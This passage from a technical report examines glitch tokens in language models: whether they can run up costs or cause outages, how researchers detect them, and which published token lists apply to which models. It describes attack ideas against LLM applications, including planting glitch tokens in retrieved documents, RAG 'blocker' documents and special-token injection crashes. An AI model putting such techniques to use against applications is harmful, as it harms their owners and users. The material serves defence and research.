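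Hupfauer, too, was worried about incoherent answers rather than cost. He called this harm denial of service because users could no longer get anything useful from the application. He wrote that an ordinary glitch token attack is not a great threat because it disrupts only the attacker's own session, but that poisoned documents make it serious by spreading it to all users. He cited a video and two of the early LessWrong posts on SolidGoldMagikarp, but reported no test of the attack.

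Other guides repeat the advice in different forms. SecureFlag, which trains developers in security, recommends filtering glitch tokens before the model processes them, which is closer to what Hupfauer proposed. SC Media, a security news site, recommends filtering them but doesn't specify what to scan.

OWASP (2026) moved Unbounded Consumption from tenth place to sixth in the new edition of its LLM Top 10, published on 3 August. A vote among practitioners counted for 75% of the ranking, and a record of 6,639 incidents for 25%. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) attributes the rise to the voters, who now worry more about cost, so the rise is not evidence about glitch tokens. Respan's summary of the new entry lists limits on input size, rate limits, timeouts, throttling and a ceiling on spending. The summary does not mention glitch tokens, but it covers only some of the controls,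 so the new edition may still mention them.

### How a glitch token could run up a bill

A model ends a reply by writing a special end token. If it never writes that token, the reply continues until it reaches a maximum length set by the application or the provider. A glitch token could cause this if the model misreads the input and then starts to repeat itself or keeps restarting its answer.

To estimate how large the effect would have to be, suppose the model writes the end marker with the same probability e at every step. The average reply is then 1/e tokens long, and the chance of reaching a limit of L tokens is about (1 − e)ᴸ. If the average reply has 300 tokens, e is 1/300 and the chance of reaching 64,000 tokens is about 10⁻⁹³. To raise that chance to 37%, the glitch token would have to lower e to 1/64,000, making the end marker more than 200 times less likely throughout the reply.

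In a real model, e changes at every step and is highest when the answer seems complete. Even so, the calculation suggests that a confused model will usually stop. Repetition is the most plausible exception. After a model has written the same line fifty times, its context contains many examples of that line following itself and none of the reply ending there.

Suppose, for illustration, that a provider charges $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. In most chat applications the model rereads the whole conversation at every turn, so the application pays for a runaway reply once when the model writes it and again each time the model reads it. A reply of L tokens followed by n more turns costs L × (p_out + n × p_in), where p_out and p_in are the prices per output and input token.

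| | 300-token reply | 64,000-token reply |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the reply | $0.0075 | $1.60 |
| Reading it again on one later turn | $0.0015 | $0.32 |
| Reading it again on ten later turns | $0.015 | $3.20 |
| Total after ten turns | $0.0225 | $4.80 |

The long reply costs about 213 times as much as the short one whatever the prices, because the costs of writing and reading are both proportional to length. At these prices, the total cost of reading the reply exceeds the cost of writing it after the fifth later turn. Many providers discount text that the model has recently read. With a 90% discount, ten more readings would cost $0.32, bringing the total to $1.92.

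A single runaway reply is therefore cheap, but ten thousand conversations like the one in the table would cost $48,000 instead of $225. The delay may become a problem before the cost does. At 80 tokens per second, a 300-token reply takes about four seconds and a 64,000-token reply takes over thirteen minutes. The longer reply also fills much of the context window, leaving less room for the rest of the conversation.

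However, an attacker who can send requests directly doesn't need a glitch token, because they can ask for a very long story. A glitch token is more useful to someone who can plant text in a document the model reads but can't send it requests, as in Hupfauer's scenario. Even then, the attacker could plant an instruction to write at length. The glitch token's main advantage might be that it looks like meaningless text, so a person or program that checks documents for hidden instructions could miss it.

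Retries could also be expensive, even if every reply is short. Suppose a programming assistant has to edit a function whose name contains a glitch token. The model misspells the name, the automatic test fails, and the application adds the failed attempt to the context and prompts the model again. If the context starts at 10,000 tokens and each attempt adds 500, the model reads 295,000 tokens and writes 10,000 in twenty attempts. At the same prices, this costs about $1.73, compared with about $0.06 for a single successful attempt.

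This seems more likely than endless text to exhaust computing time or money, because it needs only a repeated error. Tang and colleagues showed that models often get identifiers containing glitch tokens wrong. They did not test whether a model makes the same error again after it sees the failed test, so the twenty attempts are an assumption.

### How strong is the evidence?

Some older models gave far longer replies to glitch tokens than normal, so the concern has some basis. But most of the well-known failures, such as "distribute" for " SolidGoldMagikarp", are short and use no more computing time or money than correct answers.

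Research on glitch tokens has mostly measured whether answers are correct. Fan, Li and Li's *GlitchCleaner*, a paper on repairing models, describes the harm as hallucinations and unpredictable or even harmful output. A model's error rate is little help in estimating computing costs unless we also know how long the wrong answers are. The most useful experiment would run the same prompts with glitch tokens and with matched normal tokens, set a high length limit, and compare how many replies reach it.

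*Machine Against the RAG*, by Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, describes an attack closer to Hupfauer's proposal. It shows that an attacker can stop a RAG system from answering a particular query by adding one "blocker" document to its database. The system responds as if it lacked the information or as if an answer would be unsafe. Each blocker targets one query, though, whereas Hupfauer feared an outage across most or all conversations. The attack also uses little of the owner's computing power, because a refusal is usually short.

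A general outage also seems unlikely, because Tang and colleagues found that a randomly chosen glitch token barely affects how a model reads the normal words around it. An attacker could look for more damaging tokens, but a glitch token in a retrieved document still probably won't make the whole conversation unusable in a current model.

The most detailed measurements of unexpectedly long replies concern ordinary punctuation. *I sent Claude Opus 5 "- – -"* (2026), a post on the blog Austin's Nerdy Things, describes 649 calls to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 through Amazon's Bedrock service, mostly to study the kind of behaviour Hruss reported. Ten calls containing only the message "---" produced replies of between 17 and 4,867 tokens. The longest would cost about 12 cents at the prices above.

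A smaller set of 72 calls compared different messages:

| Message | Mean length of reply (tokens) |
|---|---|
| ## | 1,849 |
| --- | 1,326 |
| === | 464 |
| -- | 96 |
| hi | 34 |

The strings that produced long replies are marks in Markdown, a notation for formatting text, such as "##" for a heading and "---" for a horizontal line. The HTML code for a horizontal line, "<hr>", did not produce long replies. Like Hruss, the blogger concludes that the model treats the input as unfinished and continues it, here with an essay or a story. Such marks are presumably very common in training data, so under-training is an unlikely cause. There would be no reason to include them in a list of glitch tokens, and an application that blocked them would break much normal text.

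The effect also depended on the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). Without one, "---" led to a document in 7 to 10 of 12 calls directly to Anthropic's interface. A one-line system prompt stating that the model was chatting with a user reduced this to 0 of 24. Most public chatbots have instructions of this kind, so the problem mainly affects programs that call the model without them. The details warrant some caution because Claude itself ran the tests and drafted the analysis, although a model from OpenAI checked the findings and the blogger withdrew two of them as a result.

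In one run from the same post, the model drafted a suitable short reply within about 1,500 characters, but then got into a loop, writing "Done." 27 times and "Final." 23 times, along with other one-word lines. After more than 5,000 characters, it wrote that it was stuck in a loop and gave the reply it had drafted. The loop contained only common words and ended by itself, well short of a 64,000-token limit.

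Special tokens, which are control markers rather than glitch tokens, have caused outages. Ding, Xu and colleagues showed in *Token Injection*, a talk at Black Hat Europe in 2025, that special tokens in a user's message can crash the software that runs a model. Google, NVIDIA and Microsoft have since fixed the fault in their services. The crashes result from how the software handles control markers, so these findings do not support the claim that glitch tokens exhaust resources.

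Models sometimes write far too much, and planted text can stop a RAG system from answering. The evidence that glitch tokens in particular cause large bills or outages is weak. Some older models produced long replies, and glitch tokens could plausibly cause either problem by triggering retries. Developers therefore have reason to limit what a reply can cost, but not to single out glitch tokens as a cause.

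### The filter compared with general limits

A filter on the model's output can't prevent most of this cost, because the application has already paid for the reply by the time the filter scans it. The filter can save only the cost of having the model read the reply again, and only if the reply contains a token on the filter's list. Replies often don't, because models rarely write under-trained tokens. The loop of "Done." and "Final.", for example, would pass any glitch token filter.

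General limits work whether or not a glitch token caused the long reply. The simplest is a cap on output length, which most providers let developers set for each request. A timeout stops a request after a fixed period, and a loop detector stops it when the text becomes too repetitive. The table shows the effect of each control on the 64,000-token reply and ten later turns from the example above, assuming that the application keeps a shortened reply in the conversation and that the filter removes the whole reply.

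| Control | Total cost | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| None | $4.80 | |
| Output filter | $1.60 | The reply contains a listed token |
| 60-second timeout | $0.36 | The server stops writing when time runs out |
| Loop detector that acts after 2,000 tokens | $0.15 | The text repeats itself |
| Cap of 1,000 tokens | $0.075 | |

A token cap cuts off long answers the user wanted as well as runaway ones, so a developer should set it for the task, perhaps at 1,000 tokens for a customer-service reply and much higher for a program that writes code. A timeout saves money only if it cancels the work on the server. If the application merely stops waiting, the model may keep writing and the provider may keep charging.

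A loop detector can count how often the same line or short sequence of tokens occurs in the recent text. A rule that stopped a reply when any line appeared for the tenth time would have caught the "Done." loop, but it might also stop a legitimate table with many identical rows. It would miss a long story about a cartographer that doesn't repeat, whereas the cap would stop both the loop and the story.

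None of these controls stops a series of short, failed attempts. Stopping them requires limits on retries and total spending. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, recommends blocking runaway agents, asking a person to approve expensive actions, and limiting request rates. Respan points out that limiting the number of requests does not keep costs down if each request can be expensive. A spending limit is also useful alongside the cap, because a reply that the cap cuts off halfway through a piece of code may fail its test and trigger another attempt.

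OWASP's 2025 entry recommends timeouts, rate limits, a limit on total actions and a size limit for inputs. It does not explicitly recommend a cap on output length, which is the most direct protection against a runaway reply. Help Net Security quotes the leaders of the 2026 edition as advising developers to build systems so that "nothing important breaks" when a model is fooled. Caps and spending limits fit that principle well because developers do not need to know in advance which input will cause trouble.

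If a developer wants to filter glitch tokens to save resources, scanning retrieved documents before the model reads them, as in Hupfauer's original text, is the better option. The scan can prevent a confused reply and save the resources that would be spent generating it.

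## How are glitch tokens found?

The most direct way to find glitch tokens is to ask the model to copy every entry in its vocabulary and note which ones it gets wrong, as Rumbelow and Watkins did. Most later methods are meant to produce a similar list with less work, and the choice between them depends largely on what a developer has access to. Anyone with the tokenizer can look for entries that never appear when text is tokenized. Someone who also has the model's weights can estimate which tokens got little training, or record the model's internal activity as it reads each one. Customers of a commercial model usually have only an API, which takes and returns text, so they have to rely on the model's answers.

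### Checking the tokenizer

Land and Bartolo begin with the check for unreachable tokens described in the first section. They decode every ID, encode the resulting text again, and flag the entries that come back with a different ID. The check doesn't involve the model, so it takes almost no compute.

The check doesn't work on incomplete tokens, because they don't decode to valid text. Land and Bartolo list them separately, along with special tokens, which they recognise by their angle or square brackets. They exclude incomplete and unreachable tokens from the later steps, because test prompts containing them are hard to generate automatically.

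The check is good at finding configuration mistakes. In Google's Gemma models, it flagged the tokens for HTML tags because the tokenizer was splitting the tags up before it looked for matching tokens. The Gemma team released a fix after Land and Bartolo reported the problem. The check also flagged more than 200 OLMo tokens that stand for combinations of spaces and line breaks, although many of them appeared in the training data. Part of the cause was a change in the tokenizer software. An unreachable token can therefore be well trained, and the check's result holds only for the software version used.

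The check cannot find " SolidGoldMagikarp", which decodes and encodes without any problem. Finding tokens like this requires some evidence about training or behaviour.

### Estimating training from the weights

Land and Bartolo's main method measures the two signs of poor training described in the first section: input embeddings that stay small and output embeddings that drift in a common direction.

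For the input table, the measure is the length of the token's row. If the row xᵢ has d numbers, its length is

‖xᵢ‖ = √(xᵢ₁² + xᵢ₂² + … + xᵢd²)

and a short row suggests an under-trained token. This measure works without any known examples of unused tokens.

The output measure does need such examples. Land and Bartolo take a set R of tokens that the model almost certainly never saw, such as placeholders that the developer reserved for later use or byte values that never occur in valid text. They average the output embeddings of these tokens:

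u_ref = (1/|R|) Σ uᵢ, summed over the tokens i in R

They then calculate the cosine distance between this average and the output embedding of every token in the vocabulary:

Cᵢ = 1 − (uᵢ · u_ref) / (‖uᵢ‖ ‖u_ref‖)

The distance is 0 when two rows point in exactly the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. Suppose the rows are two-dimensional and the unused tokens have the rows (3, 1) and (1, 3), so u_ref is (2, 2). A token with the row (4, 5) has a distance of about 0.006 and looks untrained, while a token with the row (5, −2) has a distance of about 0.61 and looks normal.

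For models that use one table for both input and output, Land and Bartolo use the cosine distance, because training adjusts every row at every step and unused rows don't stay small. For models with separate tables, they use the length of the input row. This also avoids wrongly flagging a start-of-text marker that the model reads but never writes, since its input row is well trained even though its output row looks untrained.

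The exact formula seems to matter little. Land and Bartolo tried five measures on OLMo v1.7, including two that correct for a direction shared by all embeddings. With each measure, the most suspicious 2% of the vocabulary contained 175 to 179 tokens that failed the later prompt test. The training recipe can matter more. The developers of the first OLMo model did not use weight decay, so only the output measures worked for it. Developers often don't document how they applied weight decay, so someone studying an unfamiliar model should probably compare both tables.

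These measures give a ranking with no natural cut-off, so Land and Bartolo test the top 2% of tokens with three prompts. One shows a device that repeats its input, with about twenty identical examples that all contain the token. Another imitates a chat in which the assistant explains the meaning of a string and begins its answer by quoting it. The last repeats the token many times. The model writes three tokens after each prompt, and the program records the highest probability that the target token reaches at any of these nine positions. It confirms the token as under-trained only if this probability is below 1%.

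This standard is strict. If the model gives a token a 5% chance after twenty examples, something is clearly wrong, but the token does not count as confirmed. Land and Bartolo accept that some tokens that fail it can still cause errors.

They applied the method to 24 models. They usually confirmed between 5% and 50% of the tokens they tested, or 0.1–1% of the whole vocabulary, but some models fell well outside that range:

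| Model | Vocabulary | Tested | Confirmed | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamba v0.1 | 65,536 | 1,280 | 6 | 0.01% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 639 | 20 | 0.06% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 32,000 | 637 | 53 | 0.17% |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 800 | 0.31% |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 556 | 0.43% |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 3,161 | 1.23% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,966 | 2,450 | 1.62% |

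The two Gemma models have the same vocabulary, but the smaller one has about four times as many confirmed tokens, so the vocabulary alone can't explain the count.

Land and Bartolo test only 2% of the vocabulary, so the share they find to fail cannot exceed 2%. This limit hardly mattered for OLMo v1.7, where the top 2% of the ranking contained 92% of the failures. In Qwen1.5 32B, however, 83% of the tested tokens failed, so there were probably many more failures just below the cut-off. A developer who sees a failure rate that high should keep testing further down the ranking until failures become rare.

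All 24 models use byte-pair encoding. Land and Bartolo warn that the results could be quite different for Unigram, a less common vocabulary-building method that does not leave behind the same kind of fragments.

### Searching with fewer tests

Three other tools use the model's behaviour on some tokens to guess where the remaining glitch tokens are. Their developers mostly judge them by precision, the share of flagged tokens that are glitch tokens, and recall, the share of all glitch tokens that the tool finds. Some also report F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R).

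**GlitchHunter**, from *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, relies on the tendency of glitch tokens to cluster in the embedding space. It works in rounds:

1. It links each token to its 50 nearest neighbours. The strength of a link is exp(−max(0, d − ρ)/σ), where d is the distance between the two tokens, ρ is the distance to the nearest neighbour, and σ adjusts the scale to how crowded the area is. Closer tokens therefore have stronger links.
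2. It divides this network into clusters with the Leiden algorithm, a standard method for finding groups of closely linked points.
3. It takes a random 5% of each cluster and asks the model to repeat, spell and count the characters of each sampled token.
4. It keeps the clusters whose samples contain glitch tokens, drops the rest, and starts again with the tokens that remain. It stops when a round removes nothing.

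On eight open models, GlitchHunter had an average precision of 99.44% and an average recall of 63.20%. It processed 0.54 million tokens per model, about 27% of the 2.03 million needed to test the whole vocabulary. Testing a random 27% would find only about 27% of the glitch tokens, so the clustering helps. The paper reports an average running time of 72 minutes and 41 seconds, but its figures for the eight models average ten minutes more. Testing the whole vocabulary took about six hours.

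The sampling step probably explains much of the missing 37%. Suppose a cluster of 100 tokens contains ten glitch tokens. A random sample of five has a 58% chance of missing all ten, and the tool then drops the cluster permanently. The near-perfect precision is harder to explain, because a cluster that the tool keeps could also contain normal tokens. Repeated rounds may separate the normal tokens from the glitch tokens, or the tool may test each remaining token individually at the end.

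**GlitchProber** uses the differences in attention weights and MLP values that Zhang and colleagues measured. It first prompts the model to repeat a random 10% of the vocabulary and labels each token as normal or glitch. As the model processes these tokens, the tool records the model's internal values in selected layers (19 to 28 of the 32 layers in Llama 2) and compresses them to 75 numbers per token. It uses these numbers to train a support vector machine, a standard classifier that looks for a boundary between two groups of points.

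The tool runs the model only once for each remaining token to get the numbers for the classifier, whereas a normal repetition test takes about twenty passes, one for each token of the answer. If the classifier flags a token, the tool runs the repetition test and keeps the token only if the token fails the test.

GlitchProber's precision is 100% by definition. Zhang and colleagues define a glitch token as one that fails the repetition test, and the tool reports only tokens that have failed it. Without this final check, the average F1 falls to about 0.52. Judging from the scores, only about 30–50% of the tokens the classifier flags fail the test, depending on the model. The classifier can therefore shorten the list of candidates but cannot replace the test.

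The paper's abstract reports an average F1 of 0.86, but the average in the main comparison with other tools is 0.78, with a recall of 64.47%. The 0.86 matches the average in a separate experiment on the tool's components. A larger training sample might account for the difference. On Llama 2, increasing the sample from 10% to 30% of the vocabulary raised F1 from 0.82 to 0.85, which is also the score for Llama 2 in the components experiment.

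**GlitchMiner** searches for tokens that make the model uncertain. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, ask a model to repeat a token and measure the entropy of its prediction at the point where the copy should appear:

H = −Σ pᵥ log pᵥ, summed over every token v in the vocabulary

If the model gives one token a 99% probability and another the remaining 1%, the entropy H is about 0.06 (using natural logarithms). If it spreads the probability evenly over 1,000 tokens, H is about 6.9. High entropy suggests that the model cannot identify the token it is supposed to copy.

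Calculating H for every token would take about as long as testing every token, so GlitchMiner estimates most of the values. It starts from a token t₀ and calculates both its entropy and the gradient, which describes how the entropy would change if the input embedding changed slightly. It then estimates the entropy of the 32 nearest tokens:

Ĥ(t) = H(t₀) + ∇H(t₀) · (xₜ − xₜ₀)

The tool measures the actual entropy of the eight tokens with the highest estimates, and the one with the highest actual entropy becomes the next starting point. It considers only close neighbours because a straight-line estimate becomes less accurate with distance. A candidate counts as a glitch token only if the model fails to repeat it correctly in response to each of three different repetition prompts.

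Across ten models from five families, an average of 612 of the first 1,000 tokens that GlitchMiner selected were glitch tokens. The average rose to 980 after 2,000 tokens, so the success rate fell from 61% in the first thousand to 37% in the second. Wu and colleagues report that GlitchMiner found about 10% more glitch tokens than the best earlier method with the same number of tests. They compared it with GlitchHunter and Land and Bartolo's method but left out GlitchProber because it needs labelled examples. Tools score well on their measure by finding many glitch tokens quickly, so the results don't show what share of all glitch tokens GlitchMiner would eventually find.

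Wu and colleagues argue that entropy is a more general sign of a glitch token than a particular pattern in the embeddings, which may differ between models. But using entropy assumes that a model is uncertain when it misreads a token. When ChatGPT returned "distribute" for " SolidGoldMagikarp", it may have given the wrong word a very high probability. The entropy would then be low, and the search could miss a serious failure.

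The recall figures for these tools are not directly comparable, because each research group uses its own standard for what counts as a glitch token. When Zhang and colleagues tested GlitchHunter on five models, its average recall was only 26.52%. Llama-2-7b-chat was tested in both that study and GlitchHunter's original evaluation. GlitchHunter found 1,955 glitch tokens in the model in Zhang and colleagues' test, compared with 1,494 in the original evaluation. But its recall fell from 65% to 30%, because Zhang and colleagues counted 6,425 glitch tokens in the model, while the original figures imply about 2,300.

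Zhang and colleagues report that GlitchProber took about an hour and a half per model, compared with nearly 27 hours for a full test. But the full test seems to have included spelling and counting as well as repetition, so some of the time difference may come from that extra work.

In these two papers, a full test took between four hours and two and a half days per model. A developer has to run it only once for each version of a model and can easily divide the work among several machines. The shortcuts made sense for researchers who wanted to survey many models on limited hardware. For a developer who needs a complete list for one model, saving a day of computing does not seem worth missing more than a third of the glitch tokens.

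### Testing every token

GlitchQuiz is a full test of this kind. Tang and colleagues introduced it in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* and report that it detects more glitch tokens than earlier methods. It uses the same three tasks as GlitchHunter but asks each question in more ways. For *GlitchPatch*, Tang and colleagues ran the three tasks on the entire vocabularies of ten models, with the following rules:

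| Task | Correct answer for "zedfan" | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the string | zedfan | Every byte matches |
| Spell it character by character | z, e, d, f, a, n | All characters appear in the right order |
| Count its characters | 6 | The number in the answer is right |

The test used a temperature of 0 and limited each answer to 64 tokens. For an incomplete token, the model had to list and count bytes instead. Qwen3.8-27B has 248,320 vocabulary entries, so testing it required checking 744,960 answers, or three per entry.

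The next table shows how the counts change with the definition. Percentages in the second and fourth columns are shares of the vocabulary. The last column gives the share of fourth-column tokens that failed only the counting task.

| Model | Fails repetition | Fails repetition or spelling | Fails any task | Fails only counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11,733 (9.1%) | 16,579 | 22,026 (17.2%) | 24.7% |
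| Llama-3.1-70B | 10,049 (7.8%) | 13,488 | 15,878 (12.4%) | 15.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 21,740 (8.3%) | 29,560 | 36,045 (13.8%) | 18.0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 23,464 (9.0%) | 35,152 | 48,287 (18.4%) | 27.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16,884 (6.8%) | 23,706 | 29,451 (11.9%) | 19.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 17,377 (7.0%) | 24,565 | 31,040 (12.5%) | 20.9% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 18,444 (7.4%) | 27,144 | 35,261 (14.2%) | 23.0% |
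| Mistral-7B | 3,058 (9.6%) | 4,400 | 6,240 (19.5%) | 29.5% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 12,204 (7.9%) | 17,026 | 20,444 (13.2%) | 16.7% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 11,126 (8.6%) | 15,984 | 20,426 (15.8%) | 21.8% |

It is debatable whether a token that fails only the counting task should be on the list. Tang and colleagues point out that at least 80% of each vocabulary passes this task, so the failures reflect particular tokens more than a general inability to count. But a model is more likely to miscount the letters in a fourteen-letter word than in a three-letter one, however often it saw both in training, so the high pass rate could simply mean that most tokens are short.

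The repetition test will fail some readable tokens if it requires an exact match. Land and Bartolo noticed that models often drop the space at the start of a token when they copy it, even for normal tokens.

### When only an API is available

Providers of commercial models usually keep the weights private, which rules out the embedding measures and all three search tools. Developers can still ask the model questions, and this works best if the provider publishes the tokenizer, as OpenAI does. They can then decode every ID and send the resulting strings to the model. Asking three questions about each of 200,000 vocabulary entries would cost $240, assuming 30 input tokens per question, 10 output tokens per answer, and the previous section's prices of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. The test would cost much more with a model that writes out long reasoning before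 it answers.

Land and Bartolo avoided most of this work by starting with strings that were under-trained in open models. Several of these models use OpenAI's "cl100k" tokenizer or an extended version of it, so their under-trained strings, such as "useRalative" and "$PostalCodesNL", were good candidates for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They put the strings in a Python list named "passwords" and asked the model to place each one on a separate line without changing it. They found that this prompt gave fewer false alarms than others.

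All the OpenAI models older than GPT-4o copied many of the strings incorrectly. Some then failed to identify any difference between the original and the incorrect copy, and others began to repeat themselves. GPT-4o has a different tokenizer, so the old candidates no longer applied, but the same approach produced new ones, including phrases from Chinese advertisements and the character "頃", which seemed to make the model end its reply. OpenAI has since replaced all these models, but the procedure would be the same for a newer model with a public tokenizer.

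An outdated tokenizer is less useful for finding glitch tokens. When Land and Bartolo did their research, Anthropic's developer software included a tokenizer for Claude 2 but not for Claude 3. They had no related open model to draw on, so they looked for long tokens contained in even longer ones, such as "CandidateFaciNum" in "iCandidateFaciNum", since these might be left over from merging. Some of these tokens caused errors in Claude 2.1, but none did in the Claude 3 models, which probably use a different tokenizer.

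Without access to a model's tokenizer, researchers can only guess which strings are glitch tokens. Mistral did not consistently publish tokenizer details for its commercial models, but a leaked early version of its "medium" model suggested that it was built from Llama 2 70B. Land and Bartolo therefore tried strings that are typically under-trained in Llama 2, and the medium model could not repeat them. The "large" model failed on strings that cause problems in Mistral's smaller models. These failures were also evidence of which tokenizer each model used.

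Guessing can reveal some of a model's glitch tokens but can't produce anything close to a complete list. It is also hard to tell whether a string that causes an error is one token, several tokens, or just a confusing piece of text. Most providers report the number of input tokens for each request in their billing data, so a developer can send the same prompt with and without the string and compare the counts. A difference of one suggests that the string is a single token, although it may have merged with the text next to it.

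### Why the counts differ so much

Tang and colleagues count about forty times as many glitch tokens in Llama-3.1-8B as Land and Bartolo count in Llama 3 8B, as noted in the first section. Most of the disagreement remains when both counts include only tokens the model fails to repeat, since Tang and colleagues' count is still 21 times as high (11,733 tokens against 556).

Results for two smaller models, each with a 32,000-entry vocabulary, give a better idea of the cause. The approximate figures are the number of tokens a tool found divided by its recall.

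| How the researchers tested the tokens | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Repetitive prompts, probability below 1%, top 2% of suspects only | 20 | 53 |
| Repetition, spelling and counting, with worked examples | about 2,300 | about 1,020 |
| Repetition only, without examples | 6,425 | about 2,780 |
| GlitchQuiz, repetition only | | 3,058 |
| GlitchQuiz, all three tasks | | 6,240 |

The top row shows Land and Bartolo's results. The tests with worked examples are from *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, and Zhang and colleagues ran the repetition test without examples. The researchers used slightly different versions of the models, particularly of Mistral 7B, so small differences between their results mean little.

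The wording of a prompt can greatly change how many glitch tokens a test finds. In Llama-2-7b-chat, a study that tested repetition, spelling and counting found about 2,300, while Zhang and colleagues found 6,425 using repetition alone, even though adding tasks to a repetition test cannot reduce the number of failures. The first study showed the model several correct answers and wrote the beginning of its reply, whereas Zhang and colleagues only asked a question beginning "Can you repeat the token". Many of the tokens that failed in their test were probably readable, and the model either misunderstood the request or answered in the wrong form.

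Land and Bartolo's prompts help the model even more, since they contain many copies of the token itself. A token must also do much worse to fail their test. Suppose a model gives the correct token a 30% probability and a wrong one 60%. At temperature 0 the model writes the wrong one, so the correct token fails GlitchQuiz. It passes Land and Bartolo's test because 30% is far above their 1% limit.

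Land and Bartolo tested only the most suspicious 2% of tokens, but this seems to matter less. When they tested almost the entire vocabulary of OLMo v1.7, only 0.39% of the tokens failed, still far below the 6.8–9.6% that fail GlitchQuiz's repetition task in other models. OLMo v1.7 is only one model, and the 2% limit probably did hide failures in Qwen1.5, but the result suggests that the prompts and the standard for failure account for most of the difference.

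Tang and colleagues also include incomplete tokens, which Land and Bartolo leave out. Any model has difficulty repeating or spelling these tokens, and a large vocabulary can contain many of them.

These figures measure different things, so none of them is the true number of glitch tokens. The 0.1–1% that Land and Bartolo typically confirm are tokens that the model almost never writes, even after many examples, which makes this a cautious estimate of severe under-training. The 6.8–9.6% that fail GlitchQuiz's repetition task are tokens that the model copies incorrectly when asked to repeat them, whatever the cause. The 11.9–19.5% that fail at least one of the three tasks include many tokens that the model can copy but can't spell or count.

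The repetition test is the most relevant of these for a developer whose application has to reproduce names and identifiers exactly. The result will be more useful if the test prompt resembles the application's own prompts, because the wording can change the count considerably. The weight-based method is better for checking whether a vocabulary suits a model's training data, because it is much less likely to misclassify poor spelling as poor training.

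## Which lists of known glitch tokens exist, and for which models do they hold?

There is no general list of known glitch tokens. A published list holds at best for the models its makers tested, and most of those models are now out of date. Rumbelow and Watkins published the best-known list in February 2023, and garak, NVIDIA's tool for scanning language models for weaknesses, still uses it. Land and Bartolo released a report for each open model they studied, and Tang and colleagues tested the whole vocabularies of ten open models. In *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* (2025), Finke examined a vocabulary that several OpenAI models share.

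| List | Models | Test | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023 | ChatGPT and a GPT-3 model | Repeat the string | 141 |
| garak | Whichever model the user scans | Repeat the string | The same 141, or 100 of them |
| Land and Bartolo, 2024 | 24 open models | Embeddings, then repetitive prompts | 6 to 3,161 per model |
| Finke, 2025 | GPT-5, gpt-oss and smaller versions of both | Translate the string and name its language | About 50 Chinese tokens |
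| Tang and colleagues, 2026 | Ten open models | Repeat, spell and count | 6,240 to 48,287 per model |

### The 2023 list and where its entries came from

Rumbelow and Watkins published a list of glitch token strings and a parallel list of their token IDs in the vocabulary that GPT-2 and GPT-3 share. They chose strings that ChatGPT stalled on or replaced with something else, and strings that got an insulting, sinister or bizarre reply from the GPT-3 model. They described the list as a starting point rather than definitive.

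Some answers changed during the research. ChatGPT at first repeated " Smartstocks" as "Followers". A couple of weeks later it wrote "406", and by the time of the post it stopped after the opening quotation mark.

Several entries are ordinary text. "天" is the Chinese character for "sky" or "day" and is part of the word for "today". "к" is a common letter in Russian, and "DeliveryDate" is a natural variable name in a shop's code. Searching for these strings in the output of a multilingual application would flag a lot of normal text.

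Lao Mein, in *Glitch Token Catalog*, looked for the source of every entry that was still unexplained, mostly by searching OpenWebText, and failed with only two. Many came from games and online shops:

| Token | GPT-2 ID | Source |
|---|---|---|
| cffffcc | 31957 | Colour codes for text in World of Warcraft |
| catentry | 39165 | A format for managing a shop's inventory |
| UCHIJ | 39253 | Names of add-on packs in Minecraft crash logs |
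| EStreamFrame | 43177 | A Python module for the game platform Steam |
| ÛÛ | 48396 | Descriptions of pirated games on torrent sites |
| EngineDebug | 49781 | An error log from a game built with the Unity engine |
| ?????-?????- | 31666 | Unknown |

The usernames came mainly from r/counting. In Vice's *ChatGPT Can Be Broken by Entering These Strange Words*, Watkins said that six of the tokens were the names of people in the forum's top ten. One exception is "TPPStreamerBot", whose self-described owner said it was a bot for Twitch Plays Pokémon, a game that viewers controlled together through a chat window, and that it reposted whatever the streamer wrote.

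GPT-2 has separate tokens for 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 copies of "ÃÂ", a sequence that appears when software reads text in the wrong encoding. The longer tokens probably come from a single website. Lao Mein found a site with more than 600,000 of these garbled letters in a few old comments. Byte-pair encoding should produce this doubling from a very long run of "ÃÂ". Once "ÃÂ" is a token, its most frequent neighbour is another "ÃÂ", so the algorithm joins two of them, then joins two of the results, and so on.

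Some entries are common. The token ".[" occurs in 20,604 of the 20,610 files that Lao Mein searched, mostly in references on Wikipedia. Lao Mein suggests that frequency in context matters more than the total count. If a token usually does little to help GPT-2 predict what comes next, as with a Japanese word in the middle of an English article, the model learns to give it little attention. It may then ignore the same token when prompted to repeat it. This would explain why "к" is on the list, although the model must have seen it many times in Russian text.

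### The copy in garak

garak's developers copied the 141 strings into a probe called "glitch". (A probe is a set of prompts that test for one weakness.) The strings are in the same order as in the original post, but without their token IDs. The probe puts them into six versions of a request to repeat a string, which would make 846 prompts if it tries every combination. A shorter version uses 100 of the strings to save time. Both versions are off by default, so a user has to select them.

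Garak's documentation warns that models "using the same tokenizer" are unlikely to be able to repeat the strings. The probe tests very little on most current models, because a newer tokenizer will probably split " SolidGoldMagikarp" into familiar pieces that the model can copy without trouble. A good score does not show that a model has no glitch tokens of its own. A copy of the development documentation from July 2026 still has the same description, which suggests that nobody has adapted the probe to newer vocabularies.

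The probe is also labeled with OWASP's category LLM05, but the advice to keep lists of glitch tokens is in LLM10, so someone who runs only the LLM10 probes could miss this one.

### Reports for open models

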